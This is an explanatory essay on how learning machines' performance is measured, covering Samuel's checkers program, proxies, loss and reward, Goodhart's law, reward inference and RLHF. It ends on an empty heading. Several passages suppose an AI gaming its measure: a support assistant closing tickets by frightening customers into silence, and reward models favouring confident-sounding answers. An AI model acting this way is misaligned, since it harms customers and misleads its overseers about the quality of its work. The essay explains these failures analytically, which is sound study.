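# Measuring a learning machine's performance: must the organisation specify the measure, and when does a proxy fail?

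## What does it mean to measure a learning machine's performance?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program's behaviour comes from data, or from trial and error, instead of from rules a programmer wrote. A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as junk, and a chess program learns from games. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the program to improve its performance. To do this, the procedure needs a measure, which is a rule that scores the program's behaviour or its results. The measure usually captures only part of what the organisation training the program cares about. It therefore matters whether the organisation has to specify the measure itself, and how far it can rely on that measure.

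The textbook definition of learning, from computer scientist Tom Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997), includes a performance measure. Given a class of tasks T, a performance measure P and experience E, a program learns if "its performance at tasks in T, as measured by P, improves with experience E" (as reproduced in Riddle's 1999 teaching notes). The definition does not require P to be a good measure, so a program that steadily improves on a badly chosen P is still learning.

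Mitchell's example is checkers (draughts). The task T is playing checkers, the performance measure P is the percentage of games won in a world tournament, and the experience E is games the program plays against itself. He also asks the designer to consider whether the training experience represents the performance goal. A program can play itself for a very long time and never meet the openings a tournament master would choose.

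### Samuel's checkers program

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved with play, and he demonstrated it on television in February 1956. In his 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, he reported that a computer could learn to play a better game than its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of playing time.

The goal was to win. No computer could follow every line of play to the end, so the program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it found there. The score was a weighted sum:

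score = (piece advantage) + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f stood for a feature of the position, such as mobility, and each w for the weight the program gave it. The program learned by changing the size and sign of the weights and occasionally replacing a feature with one from a reserve list.

Samuel had the program act as two players, Alpha and Beta, to decide which way to change the weights. After each move, Alpha compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current position. If the scores differed, Alpha adjusted its weights so that the earlier score would have been closer to the later one. Beta kept its weights fixed during the game and adopted Alpha's if Alpha won.

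Samuel recognised that Alpha needed "trustworthy criteria" for its performance, but the only measure available was the scoring formula that the learning was supposed to improve. His solution was to compare the program's score with one computed further along in the game, when even a crude score is more informative. He admits in a footnote that this argument has a flaw. The program could make its early and late scores agree perfectly, without learning how to play, by keeping only terms that never change, such as the number of squares on the board.

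Samuel fixed this problem by forcing the piece-advantage term into the formula and setting its sign by hand. With the sign reversed, the program would learn "give-away" checkers and get better at losing its pieces. He described this sign as, in effect, one of the instructions that define the machine's task. So although the program learned most of its weights itself, a person chose the sign that directed it towards winning.

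That part was still only a proxy for winning. After 28 games the program approached the level of "a better-than-average player", yet it had not learned to win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) noticed the same weakness in the checkers machines of the time and attributed it to their using the same strategy at every stage. Counting pieces works well for most of a game, but when few pieces remain the main problem is to manoeuvre into position.

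### Goals and measures: a support desk

Checkers has rules that settle who has won, but most organisations have nothing so definite. Several steps separate what they want from what their machine does, and part of the goal can be lost at each one. The organisation chooses a measure for its goal, and engineers turn that measure into a training signal, the score used to change the model. Training produces some behaviour, which the organisation judges with an evaluation metric.

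The trouble can start with the goal, because an organisation often has more than one. *Setting and Measuring Goals*, a chapter from a textbook on building machine-learning products, describes a company that licenses a legal chatbot to attorneys. The company wants profit, the attorneys want clients, and the chatbot's users want legal help. The engineers work on how accurately the model interprets users' questions. A more capable model may answer so many of these questions that fewer people hire an attorney. The chapter also describes a hotel-booking service where, in many experiments, better models did not increase bookings.

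Suppose a software company runs a support desk where each customer's request for help becomes a ticket. Its goal is for an AI assistant to solve customers' problems. The company cannot observe whether the software now works for every customer, so it uses a proxy, which is a measure that stands in for a goal that is hard to observe or state. The assistant earns one point for each ticket that it closes and that the customer does not reopen within seven days.

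*Setting and Measuring Goals* advises teams to write down what they want to measure, what data they will collect, and how they will compute the number from the data, in enough detail for an outsider to reproduce it. The support desk can do this easily, because the ticket system records every closure and reopening and the arithmetic is simple. But a precise measure can still reflect the goal poorly. If a customer gives up in frustration, files a new ticket about the same fault, or sees the fault return on the ninth day, the original ticket stays closed and counts as a success. A customer who reopens a solved ticket to say thank you lowers the assistant's score.

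### Loss and reward

A performance measure changes a model only when it is used as a training signal, usually a loss to reduce or a reward to increase.

Loss belongs above all to supervised learning, in which the learner gets examples together with the correct answers. The company might train a model to sort incoming tickets by topic, using ten thousand tickets that its staff have already sorted. A loss function puts a number on how far each prediction lies from the right answer, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to bring the average loss down. One common choice is

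loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct topic. If the model put 0.9 on the right topic, the loss is about 0.11. If it put only 0.1 there, the loss is about 2.30. A confident mistake costs far more than a little hesitation.

In reinforcement learning, the learner has no correct answer to compare its actions with. It acts and receives a reward, a number for how well things turned out. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Researchers call a model in this role a policy, a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. *Learning Issues*, a chapter of an artificial-intelligence textbook, likewise distinguishes a loss, which expresses closeness to the correct answer, from rewards, which express preferences where no correct answer exists.

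Rewards often come late, which makes them hard to use. The support assistant receives its point a week after a conversation of perhaps twenty messages, with no indication of which message solved the problem. Samuel's program had the same difficulty, and tended to credit the positions that allowed a spectacular move instead of the quieter positions that had led to them.

Modern chat assistants combine loss and reward. At their core is a language model, a large network of adjustable numbers that produces text one small piece at a time. Its training has two broad stages:

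- In pretraining, the model reads an enormous quantity of text and predicts, at each point, the next piece. The loss is the one given above, with p now the probability of the piece that really came next. The result can continue almost any document, including a rude one or a wrong one, because all of these occur in the text it learned from.
- In the later stage, developers change which continuations the model favours. They usually begin with supervised training on good sample answers, then move to rewards. Some rewards follow people's preferences between answers, often by way of a reward model, a second model that predicts those preferences. Others come from an automatic check, such as running a piece of code against its tests or comparing a result with a known answer. Researchers call these verifiable rewards.

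The support company would probably take a model that had already gone through both stages and train it further on its own tickets. Reinforcement learning may need many thousands of scored attempts, and the company does not want to wait a week for each score or test half-trained assistants on paying customers. Its engineers may therefore train the model on a faster measure, such as a forecast from old tickets of whether a customer would come back. That forecast is a proxy for whether the customer actually comes back, which is itself a proxy.

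### What training leaves open

Even a perfect training signal would not settle a learner's behaviour, because different behaviours can earn the same score. *Learning Issues* shows this with two imaginary learners that sort cases into positive and negative. One assumes that every unseen case is positive, and the other assumes that every unseen case is negative. Both sort all the training examples correctly but disagree about everything else. They differ in their bias, the tendency of a learner to prefer some explanations over others, which the training data do not supply.

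The support desk could face this problem in practice. If nearly all the tickets that stayed closed had both a correct fix and a confident tone, the desk cannot tell from the score whether a model has learned to find fixes or to sound sure of itself. The difference shows only when a confident answer is wrong.

Organisations look for such differences with an evaluation metric, a score that judges the model without directly changing it. Samuel had a good one. He switched the learning off, had the program follow published games, and checked how it rated the moves recorded in the books. With L for the number of legal moves that the program rated below the book moves, and H for the number it rated above them, he computed

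C = (L − H) / (L + H)

A value of 1 meant that the program ranked the book move first every time, and −1 that it ranked the book move last every time. This check did not depend on Alpha's own evaluation of positions. But an evaluation metric can still shape a model if a person uses it to choose the model's settings, as Samuel did with an earlier version. He tried several sets of weights, which scored from 0.2 to about 0.6 on this metric, and kept the best.

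Developers usually test a model on examples held back from training, but *Learning Issues* calls even this an approximation, since what counts is performance on future tasks. For example, last year's support tickets contain no questions about next year's software. And if the support company evaluates its assistant with the same seven-day rule it used in training, the evaluation will also count the customer who gave up as a success.

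People can also read too much into one striking result. Samuel's program became famous for a game against Robert Nealey, a strong human player. According to *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, a University of Alberta page, the work left a false impression that checkers was "solved", and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years. Yet Samuel acknowledged in his follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that the much-improved program still could not outplay the masters.

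### Wiener's warning and Goodhart's law

People have worried about the gap between goal and measure for almost as long as learning machines have existed. In his essay, which grew out of a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959, Wiener described a machine that acts so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot step in before it has finished. He argued, in what became one of the most quoted sentences in the field, that anyone who uses such a machine must make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire" rather than "a colorful imitation of it".

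In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner, who discovers a warehouse of unsaleable bottles six months after he should have stopped production. In another, a machine learning to conduct a nuclear war must train on war games because it cannot learn from real nuclear wars. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" and lose the country. In both cases the machine works correctly but the measure is badly chosen, and the faster the machine, the more damage it does before anyone notices.

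Goodhart's law came from central banking. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, describes its origin in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to help control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had moved most steadily with national income in cash terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 might have weakened all of them, but the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

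At a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney that year, Goodhart offered a law to cover the case: when people notice a statistical regularity and then try to use it to control something, it "will tend to collapse". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that these regularities can be genuine rather than flukes in the data.

The best-known version is shorter and came more than twenty years later. Writing about the audit of British universities, and drawing on a similar formulation by Keith Hoskin, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) put it this way: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her wording applies well beyond statistics and money, and it is more absolute, since Goodhart had claimed only that regularities tend to collapse. He had meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper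 analysis. Neither version can be used to predict how much pressure a particular measure will withstand before it fails.

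## Why might the organisation have to state the measure?

The claim that an organisation must tell a learning machine how its performance will be measured can mean three different things.

- **The organisation must write the measure down**, as a formula or rule precise enough for a computer to apply. The support desk does this with its seven-day rule.
- **The organisation must supply something that fixes a measure**, though not necessarily the measure itself. It might provide examples of good work, judgements about which of two answers is better, or a list of principles.
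- **Someone must choose a measure, knowingly or by default.** A team that downloads standard training software and leaves its settings alone has still chosen a measure, because the software comes with one.

Each claim requires less of the organisation than the one above it, so an argument can show that someone must choose a measure without showing that anyone must write it down. The best-known argument for the hypothesis comes from economics. It gives good reason to think that people have to supply values, but much weaker reason to think that they have to put those values into a formula.

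### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) treat machine learning as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. They use "prediction" broadly, to mean any use of known information to generate new information. A model that identifies a face in a photograph is predicting in this sense, as is one that forecasts next month's sales.

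Choosing the best action requires knowing the payoffs as well as making predictions. In the standard account of a decision, a person chooses an action x without knowing the state of the world, θ. A function u(x, θ) gives the payoff from each action in each state, and the best action is the one with the highest average payoff, weighted by the probability of each state. Better predictions improve the probabilities but do not change u.

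In the standard account, the decision-maker already knows u. Agrawal and colleagues instead assume that finding out what u is takes a person time and effort, and they call this work judgment. For example, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) point out in *Prediction Machines* that the chance of rain is of little use to someone who does not know how much they like staying dry or hate carrying an umbrella. When people do the work of judgment for a machine, it is sometimes called reward function engineering. They decide how much reward each action should earn in each situation, so that a machine seeking high reward will act as they want.

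The 2019 chapter includes a small model of how prediction and judgment interact. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a decision-maker can play safe and receive 10, or take a risk that pays either 20 or −10. The world is in one of two equally likely states. In each state, the risk is equally likely to pay 20 or −10, and the decision-maker does not know which. The risk therefore pays 5 on average.

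| What the decision-maker has | What she does | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither prediction nor judgment | Plays safe | 10 |
| Perfect prediction of the state | Plays safe | 10 |
| Full judgment of the payoffs | Takes the risk only if it pays 20 in both states | 12.5 |
| Both | Takes the risk whenever it pays 20 in the actual state | 15 |

These figures exclude the cost of judgment. Perfect prediction alone adds nothing here, because a decision-maker who knows the state still does not know the risky option's payoff in that state.

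That result depends on the extreme assumption that she starts with no idea which state favours the risk. Real decision-makers usually have some idea. A bank knows without a study that it should approve honest card payments and refuse fraudulent ones. But it may not know how bad each kind of mistake is, which matters whenever it is unsure whether a payment is honest.

### The card-fraud threshold

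Agrawal and colleagues use card fraud as their main illustration, and a little arithmetic makes it exact. Suppose a model gives a payment the probability p of being fraudulent. Let C be the cost of refusing an honest customer and L the loss from approving a fraud, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. Approving the payment then costs pL on average, and declining it costs (1 − p)C. The bank should decline when

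pL > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

If a fraud would cost the bank $180 and refusing an honest customer would cost it $20, the threshold is 20/200, or 0.10. If refusing the customer would cost $60 instead, the threshold is 60/240, or 0.25.

Two banks could therefore buy the same model, get the same prediction of 0.15 for the same payment, and rightly make opposite decisions. Approving the payment would cost either bank $27 on average. The bank with the $20 cost declines it, since declining would cost only $17 on average, while the bank with the $60 cost approves it, since declining would cost $51.

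The disagreement would disappear if the model became perfect, because every prediction would then be 0 or 1 and any threshold in between would lead to the same decisions. So the sharper the predictions, the less it matters whether the bank has its costs exactly right. But a fraud model is unlikely to become perfect, because fraudsters change their methods in response to the system the bank uses.

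Medical decisions have the same structure, with higher stakes. The 2019 chapter quotes an imagined machine report on a patient's liver: a 66.6 percent chance that the mass is benign, a 33.3 percent chance that it is malignant, and a 0.1 percent chance that it is not real. Whether to perform a biopsy depends on how good or bad it would be to do so, or to do nothing, in each case, and the report doesn't include those values.

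A bank that never thinks about C and L still chooses a measure by default. Suppose it wants to be right as often as possible, so it declines any payment that is more likely than not to be fraudulent. Its threshold is 0.5, and C/(C + L) equals 0.5 only when C and L are equal. Without meaning to, the bank has treated refusing an honest customer as exactly as bad as a $180 fraud. In *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, Bryan and Gans (2026) make the related point that when people combine a model's predictions with their own checks and analysis, training the model for the highest overall accuracy is generally not the best policy, because its value depends on the decisions around it.

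The bank can train a model that only estimates probabilities and apply the threshold afterwards, so it does not have to give the model the costs. It can also build the costs into training, though this can backfire.

### Where do the payoffs come from?

The arithmetic is easy once someone has supplied C and L, but the economist Andrea Prat of Columbia University thinks supplying them is the hard part. In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019), Prat calls the usual assumption that decision-makers know their payoffs "highly unrealistic", and asks what it costs a bank in the long term to approve a fraud or treat a legitimate payment as suspicious.

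A machine could estimate part of the cost of a wrongful refusal from the bank's records. The bank can look up how many customers closed their accounts after one, and how much business similar customers brought in over the following years. Agrawal and colleagues therefore go too far, for costs of this kind, when they write that determining payoffs is not a prediction problem.

But the records help only after someone has decided what to look for. That means deciding whether "profit" is this quarter's profit or the next ten years', and whether a customer's embarrassment counts if her card fails in front of her guests at a restaurant but she stays with the bank. A model can forecast how often this happens, but the bank's past payments can't show how much it should matter.

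Prat gives an example in which even the forecasting is hard. Many university admissions offices are turning to AI to choose applicants, and a model trained on past students might predict a new applicant's grades fairly well. But the university's long-term goal is closer to having graduates whose later lives add to its reputation and finances. Grades are probably connected to that goal, but nobody is sure how. Prat doubts that more data would settle this, and suggests theory-driven studies of past students or more qualitative methods.

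He also describes the temptation this creates. If the university tells its leaders to admit students who will get high grades, it can easily check how well they have done, but the result may have little to do with what the university wants. Telling them to improve its long-term academic reputation is closer to the real aim, but their success is much harder to assess. An organisation choosing a training signal faces the same trade-off and will be strongly tempted to choose a number it can compute.

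### Supplying a measure without writing it

All this supports the claim that people have to supply values, but the economists' own account suggests that they need not write them down. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, hold that people exercise judgment when nobody can describe the objective well enough to code it. On that definition, an organisation cannot write judgment down in advance. For example, an experienced fraud analyst may see that the bank should let an odd-looking payment through, but be unable to give a rule that would identify the next one.

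The same paper suggests how a machine might still acquire some of this judgment. Each time the analyst overrules the machine, her decision becomes data, and with enough of this data the machine may learn to predict her decisions. The paper also lists obstacles. Some situations are too rare to provide enough examples, some information is unavailable for privacy reasons, and workers may sabotage the training if the machine is meant to replace them.

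Automation seems a harder case, because a machine that acts alone has no analyst to overrule it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, write that automation "requires pre-specifying judgment". Whether this requires a written measure depends on what counts as specifying. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) hold that people can fully automate a decision only if they can specify the desired action for every prediction the machine might make. They then describe self-driving cars that learn by imitation. People drove millions of kilometres in cars that recorded both the road and the driver's responses, and machines learned to predict what a driver would do. The drivers supplied the desired actions by driving, without putting a number on the harm of braking too late.

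So the economists' argument supports the claim that people must supply something that determines a measure. They can supply examples, or comparisons between answers, from which a machine can learn a measure.

### Can every goal become a score?

An organisation that wants to write its measure down also needs a goal that a score can represent. Many reinforcement learning researchers assume that every goal qualifies. This assumption is called the reward hypothesis and is associated with Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders. As quoted in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), the hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a reward over time, where the reward is a single number. A goal therefore fits the hypothesis only if a single number can capture it, averages deal properly with chance,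 and the numbers add up over time.

A single number can represent preferences only if they are consistent. If a company prefers plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A, no scores can match those preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. Organisations can end up with such circular preferences more easily than individuals. Suppose three managers rank the plans A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each manager is consistent, yet by majority vote A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

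Averaging scores brings further conditions. Suppose two customers have equally urgent faults and only one engineer is free. The company thinks tossing a coin is fairer than picking a customer. If a is the score when the first customer gets the engineer and b is the score when the second does, the coin toss has an average score of (a + b)/2, which can't be higher than both a and b. The company could fix this by scoring the fairness of the procedure as well as its result. An absolute priority is harder to accommodate. If the company would not accept any chance of leaking customers' data, however many tickets it solved in return, no finite penalty for a leak is large enough, because when the probability of a leak is low enough, the average penalty is smaller than the value of one more solved ticket.

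John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the general result in the 1940s. A decision-maker will choose as though she were maximising the average of some score if she can compare any two gambles, has no cycles in her preferences, and meets the two conditions that the coin toss and the leak violate.

Adding rewards up over time brings one more condition, at least when the reward can depend only on the current situation and what the machine does in it. Researchers call such a reward Markov. If two different histories lead to the same situation, the organisation must rank what could happen next in the same way after both. Abel and colleagues consider a designer who must convey a task to a learner through reward alone. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths the learner might take. For each of these kinds, they prove that some tasks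 have no Markov reward that captures them. In one example with four possible policies, any such reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal also makes the unacceptable fourth one optimal.

For example, suppose a shop's assistant decides each day whether to offer a discount, and the only two situations are weekdays and weekends. The assistant's choices don't affect which situation comes next. The shop would be happy with discounts only on weekdays or only at weekends. It does not want discounts every day, which would cost too much, or no discounts at all, which would drive customers away.

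Let D₁ be the total reward that the assistant collects on weekdays if it offers discounts then, and D₀ the total if it does not. Let E₁ and E₀ be the same totals for weekends. The four policies score as follows:

- Weekdays only: D₁ + E₀
- Weekends only: D₀ + E₁
- Every day: D₁ + E₁
- Never: D₀ + E₀

The two acceptable policies together score D₁ + D₀ + E₁ + E₀, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So whatever rewards the shop chooses, the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones. If the shop sets the rewards so that both acceptable policies are optimal, the unacceptable ones are optimal too.

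The shop can avoid this problem in two ways. It can settle on weekday discounts and reward only those, giving up a freedom it may not need. Or it can let the reward depend on what the assistant did earlier in the week. The support desk's seven-day rule already depends on past actions, since whether the assistant loses a point for a reopened ticket depends on when it closed the ticket. But the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, so rewards that use history freely are hard to learn from.

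The proof therefore limits one common kind of score, and an organisation can often get round it by changing what the machine keeps track of. Abel and colleagues provide an efficient procedure that finds a suitable Markov reward for a given task and environment, or reports that none exists. But Alice has to describe her task completely before she can use it, and organisations seldom do that. Even in a toy world where a robot must reach a goal square and avoid a fire, the instruction to reach the goal as quickly as possible does not distinguish between a robot that walks straight into the fire and one that stays at the start forever. In a real kitchen, someone would also have to put a dollar value on a scuffed wall or a clean fork dropped on the floor.

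### What employers leave unstated

Employers do not make such lists for people either. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what the worker will receive for every action in every possible situation, and hardly any real contract comes close to that.

One reason is that thinking ahead takes effort. Agrawal and colleagues quote the economist Jean Tirole's example of a contract that should tie its price to the price of oil. Anyone could foresee that oil might become more expensive, but the two sides may never think of it, and searching for every such possibility would not be worth the effort. Herbert Simon gave a further reason in 1951, which applies to employment. Often nobody can specify in advance what an employee should do in each situation, so the contract settles who has the right to decide.

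A job description can be short because law and custom fill in much of what it leaves out. Nobody tells a new employee at the support desk not to close tickets by frightening customers into silence, or not to read a customer's bank details aloud in a café. If she does either, she cannot defend herself by saying that her one-page job description doesn't mention it. Courts read unstated duties into contracts. Colleagues enforce other duties by disapproving, and customers by taking their business elsewhere.

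An AI assistant that earns one point per closed ticket does not automatically get the same help. It still earns the point if it closes a ticket by frightening the customer into silence. Its pretraining text covers many of the unwritten rules, and it can often state them when asked. But if breaking one of those rules closes more tickets, training on this reward will push the assistant towards breaking it.

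Salaries also protect employers from omissions in their performance measures. A salaried employee gains little by closing one more ticket dishonestly, and her manager can judge her work as a whole. A model in reinforcement learning is more like a salesperson paid entirely on commission. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that as prediction improves, employers will rely even less on commission-like pay, because more of the remaining work will require judgment that objective performance measures cannot capture.

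The comparison with employment badly weakens the claim that an organisation must write down its whole measure. Organisations have never managed to do this for people, yet they get useful work done. They also don't have to settle everything before the work begins. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that machines handle the most common situations, where people already know the right action, and the rarest, where a fixed default is the best anyone can do. People decide the cases in between as they arise. A bank could apply its threshold to ordinary payments and pass unusual ones to an analyst, without writing down a payoff for the unusual ones. This works only if the analyst has time to step in. Wiener's machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for that, so it would need its instructions beforehand.

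The comparison also slightly weakens the claim that the organisation itself must supply whatever fixes the measure. Much of what guides a good employee comes from her society rather than her employer. A company that starts with a ready-made language model likewise inherits values that other people put in the model. But these values are general. Law and custom may forbid a bank to refuse customers because of their religion, but they do not determine whether a wrongful refusal costs the bank $20 or $60.

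## Can the measure be learned from people instead of written down?

An organisation that cannot write down its measure can still show a machine what it wants. Self-driving cars, for example, have learned from recordings of human drivers. Milli (2022) argues in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* that a written specification is only one kind of evidence about a goal. People also give evidence when they demonstrate a task, say which of two attempts was better, push a robot's arm away or switch the robot off. But a machine can learn from this evidence only with some assumption about how people's behaviour relates to what they want.

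### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the machine learns behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

Learning a reward from people can be more useful than copying their behaviour. If a machine only imitates Maria, who works at the support desk, it has no examples to copy when the company launches a new product. A machine that has learned her goal, getting customers' software working again, can look for new ways to achieve it. Learning the reward also means that nobody has to set some difficult trade-offs by hand. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a programmer who writes a reward for driving and has to decide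 exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

Ng and Russell began with the easy case, in which the person behaves optimally. Even then, the behaviour does not determine the reward. If every action earns zero, all behaviour is equally good, so the all-zero reward fits any behaviour. More plausible rewards can also fit the same behaviour. If Maria always passes billing disputes to her manager, she may care about customers and know that the manager handles disputes better, or she may care only about keeping her own queue short.

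Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They proposed choosing rewards that are small and mostly zero, and under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This gives the machine a definite answer, but meeting these criteria is no evidence that a reward is Maria's.

Observing Maria in different circumstances gives better evidence. If the company lets her issue refunds herself and she still passes every dispute on, a wish to keep the queue short becomes the more likely explanation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that when people's choices include some randomness, observing them in two sufficiently different environments can determine their reward, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. Observing people who have the same reward but discount the future at different rates can do the same.

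### Separating goals from mistakes

These results assume that the machine has a correct model of how a person gets from goals to actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, where the planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's biases and lapses. The machine must infer both the reward and the planner from behaviour alone.

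Suppose Maria's replies become short and careless late on Fridays. She may want to solve customers' problems but be too tired to do it well. Or she may want to go home, and careless replies let her leave sooner. An assistant should write careful replies on Friday afternoons if it accepts the first explanation, and careless ones if it accepts the second.

More observation alone cannot settle this, because for any reward there is a planner that, when given that reward, produces exactly Maria's behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

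Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, favours the wrong explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. One very simple explanation gives Maria a reward of 1 for whatever she does and has her maximise it. This takes hardly more code than a description of her behaviour, and it implies that she never makes a mistake. A realistic explanation takes more code because it must also describe how strongly each bias affects her and when.

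Preferring simpler accounts of Maria's behaviour does not even distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we take any plausible account, multiply its reward by −1, and replace its planner with one that pursues the reverse of its reward, the two changes cancel out. The new account predicts the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer. Yet a machine that maximised the reversed reward on her behalf would work against everything she wants.

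People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree, so the argument does not show that people's goals are unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone, which the paper calls normative assumptions. A machine needs some too. The company could supply one by telling it that tired employees write worse replies than they would like to.

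Most methods for learning the measure from people assume that they choose nearly optimally, with random slips. But people's errors are often systematic. For example, people tend to be more impatient about an hour's wait now than about an hour's wait a year from now. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, hold that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, and they work out exactly which errors the standard models can tolerate. They also cite experiments in which a wrong model of the person led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them.

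Asking people a different question sometimes helps reveal what they want. Milli considers people who give in to temptation, such as someone who watches video clips until two in the morning. A machine that treats every clip as a considered choice cannot learn what she would want on reflection. But if she foresees the temptation, she can say which apps she would like to have on her phone tomorrow, and Milli proves that enough comparisons between such sets of apps reveal her preferences. This method still requires the designer to know that temptation is the problem.

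### Training on comparisons

Developers of language models mostly ask people to compare answers. Someone who cannot write or define a good poem can often say which of two poems is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns these comparisons into a reward.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known early example, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to label data, who first wrote sample answers. Supervised training on about 13,000 prompts then turned GPT-3, a pretrained language model, into a starting policy.

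To collect comparisons, the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons. The data for this step covered about 33,000 prompts.

**Fit a reward model.** The reward model gives each answer y a score r(y). The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

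If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if A scores 1 point more than B, and to 88 percent if A scores 2 points more. Training lowers the loss −ln p, where p is now the probability the model gave to the choice people made. When people choose the answer the model scored 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. When they choose the other answer, it is 1.31.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 points to every answer's score would change nothing. It also allows for the possibility that a person may choose the worse answer by chance, which is more likely when the two scores are close. It does not allow for a mistake that most people share, such as trusting a confident tone. If the contractors reliably prefer confident answers, the reward model will give answers higher scores for sounding confident.

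**Maximise the score, minus a penalty.** Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to earn high scores. The reward model has only seen answers like the ones people compared, and it may give absurdly high scores to answers that look very different. Developers therefore usually charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. They maximise

average score − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy, and β sets the size of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a number for how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. To compute it, take the answers that the trained policy gives, and average

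ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

over them. If the two policies give every answer the same probability, the divergence is 0. It grows as the trained policy concentrates on answers that the starting policy would rarely give.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives an exact solution to this problem. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r(y)/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

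The size of β matters a lot when people disagree. Suppose that, for a certain question, 60 percent of labellers prefer a brief answer and 40 percent prefer a detailed one, and that the starting policy gives each answer half the time. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these preferences with a score difference of about 0.41.

| β | Share of brief answers after training | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.02 |
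| 0.1 | 98% | 0.61 |

With the weaker penalty, the model almost always gives the answer that only a modest majority of labellers preferred. The labellers did not choose that result, and an engineer who set β to make training run well may not have noticed that it also determines how much the minority's preferences count.

With this method, OpenAI improved its models' answers, as judged by labellers, without writing a formula for a good answer. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for GPT-3.

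OpenAI did have to decide whose judgements to use. Ouyang and colleagues say they trained the model on the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". Those people agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. In a preliminary check, labellers who had produced none of the training data liked the results about as much as those who had, which suggests that the model had learned more than the original labellers' quirks. But the new labellers were also contractors following OpenAI's instructions.

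During training, OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when criteria conflicted. In the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The contractors could therefore rank the same two answers differently at the two stages, even though their own preferences hadn't changed.

When the same labellers train a model and then judge it, good results show that the model satisfies them, but not that their judgements capture what the developers care about. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an earlier OpenAI paper (2019), called this practice "perilous" for that reason.

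Reward models get their values from more than their labellers. Developers usually build one from an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that some of that model's leanings survive. The study compared ten leading reward models and found consistent differences in values between those built on Llama and those built on Gemma, two families of language models. Differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models, using the same source and quantity of preference data. A company's choice of base model therefore partly determines its measure, even if the company chose the model for its price.

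Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says preference training mainly helps with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and directly raise the probability of the preferred answers. They still need people's comparisons and usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Treating the written measure as evidence

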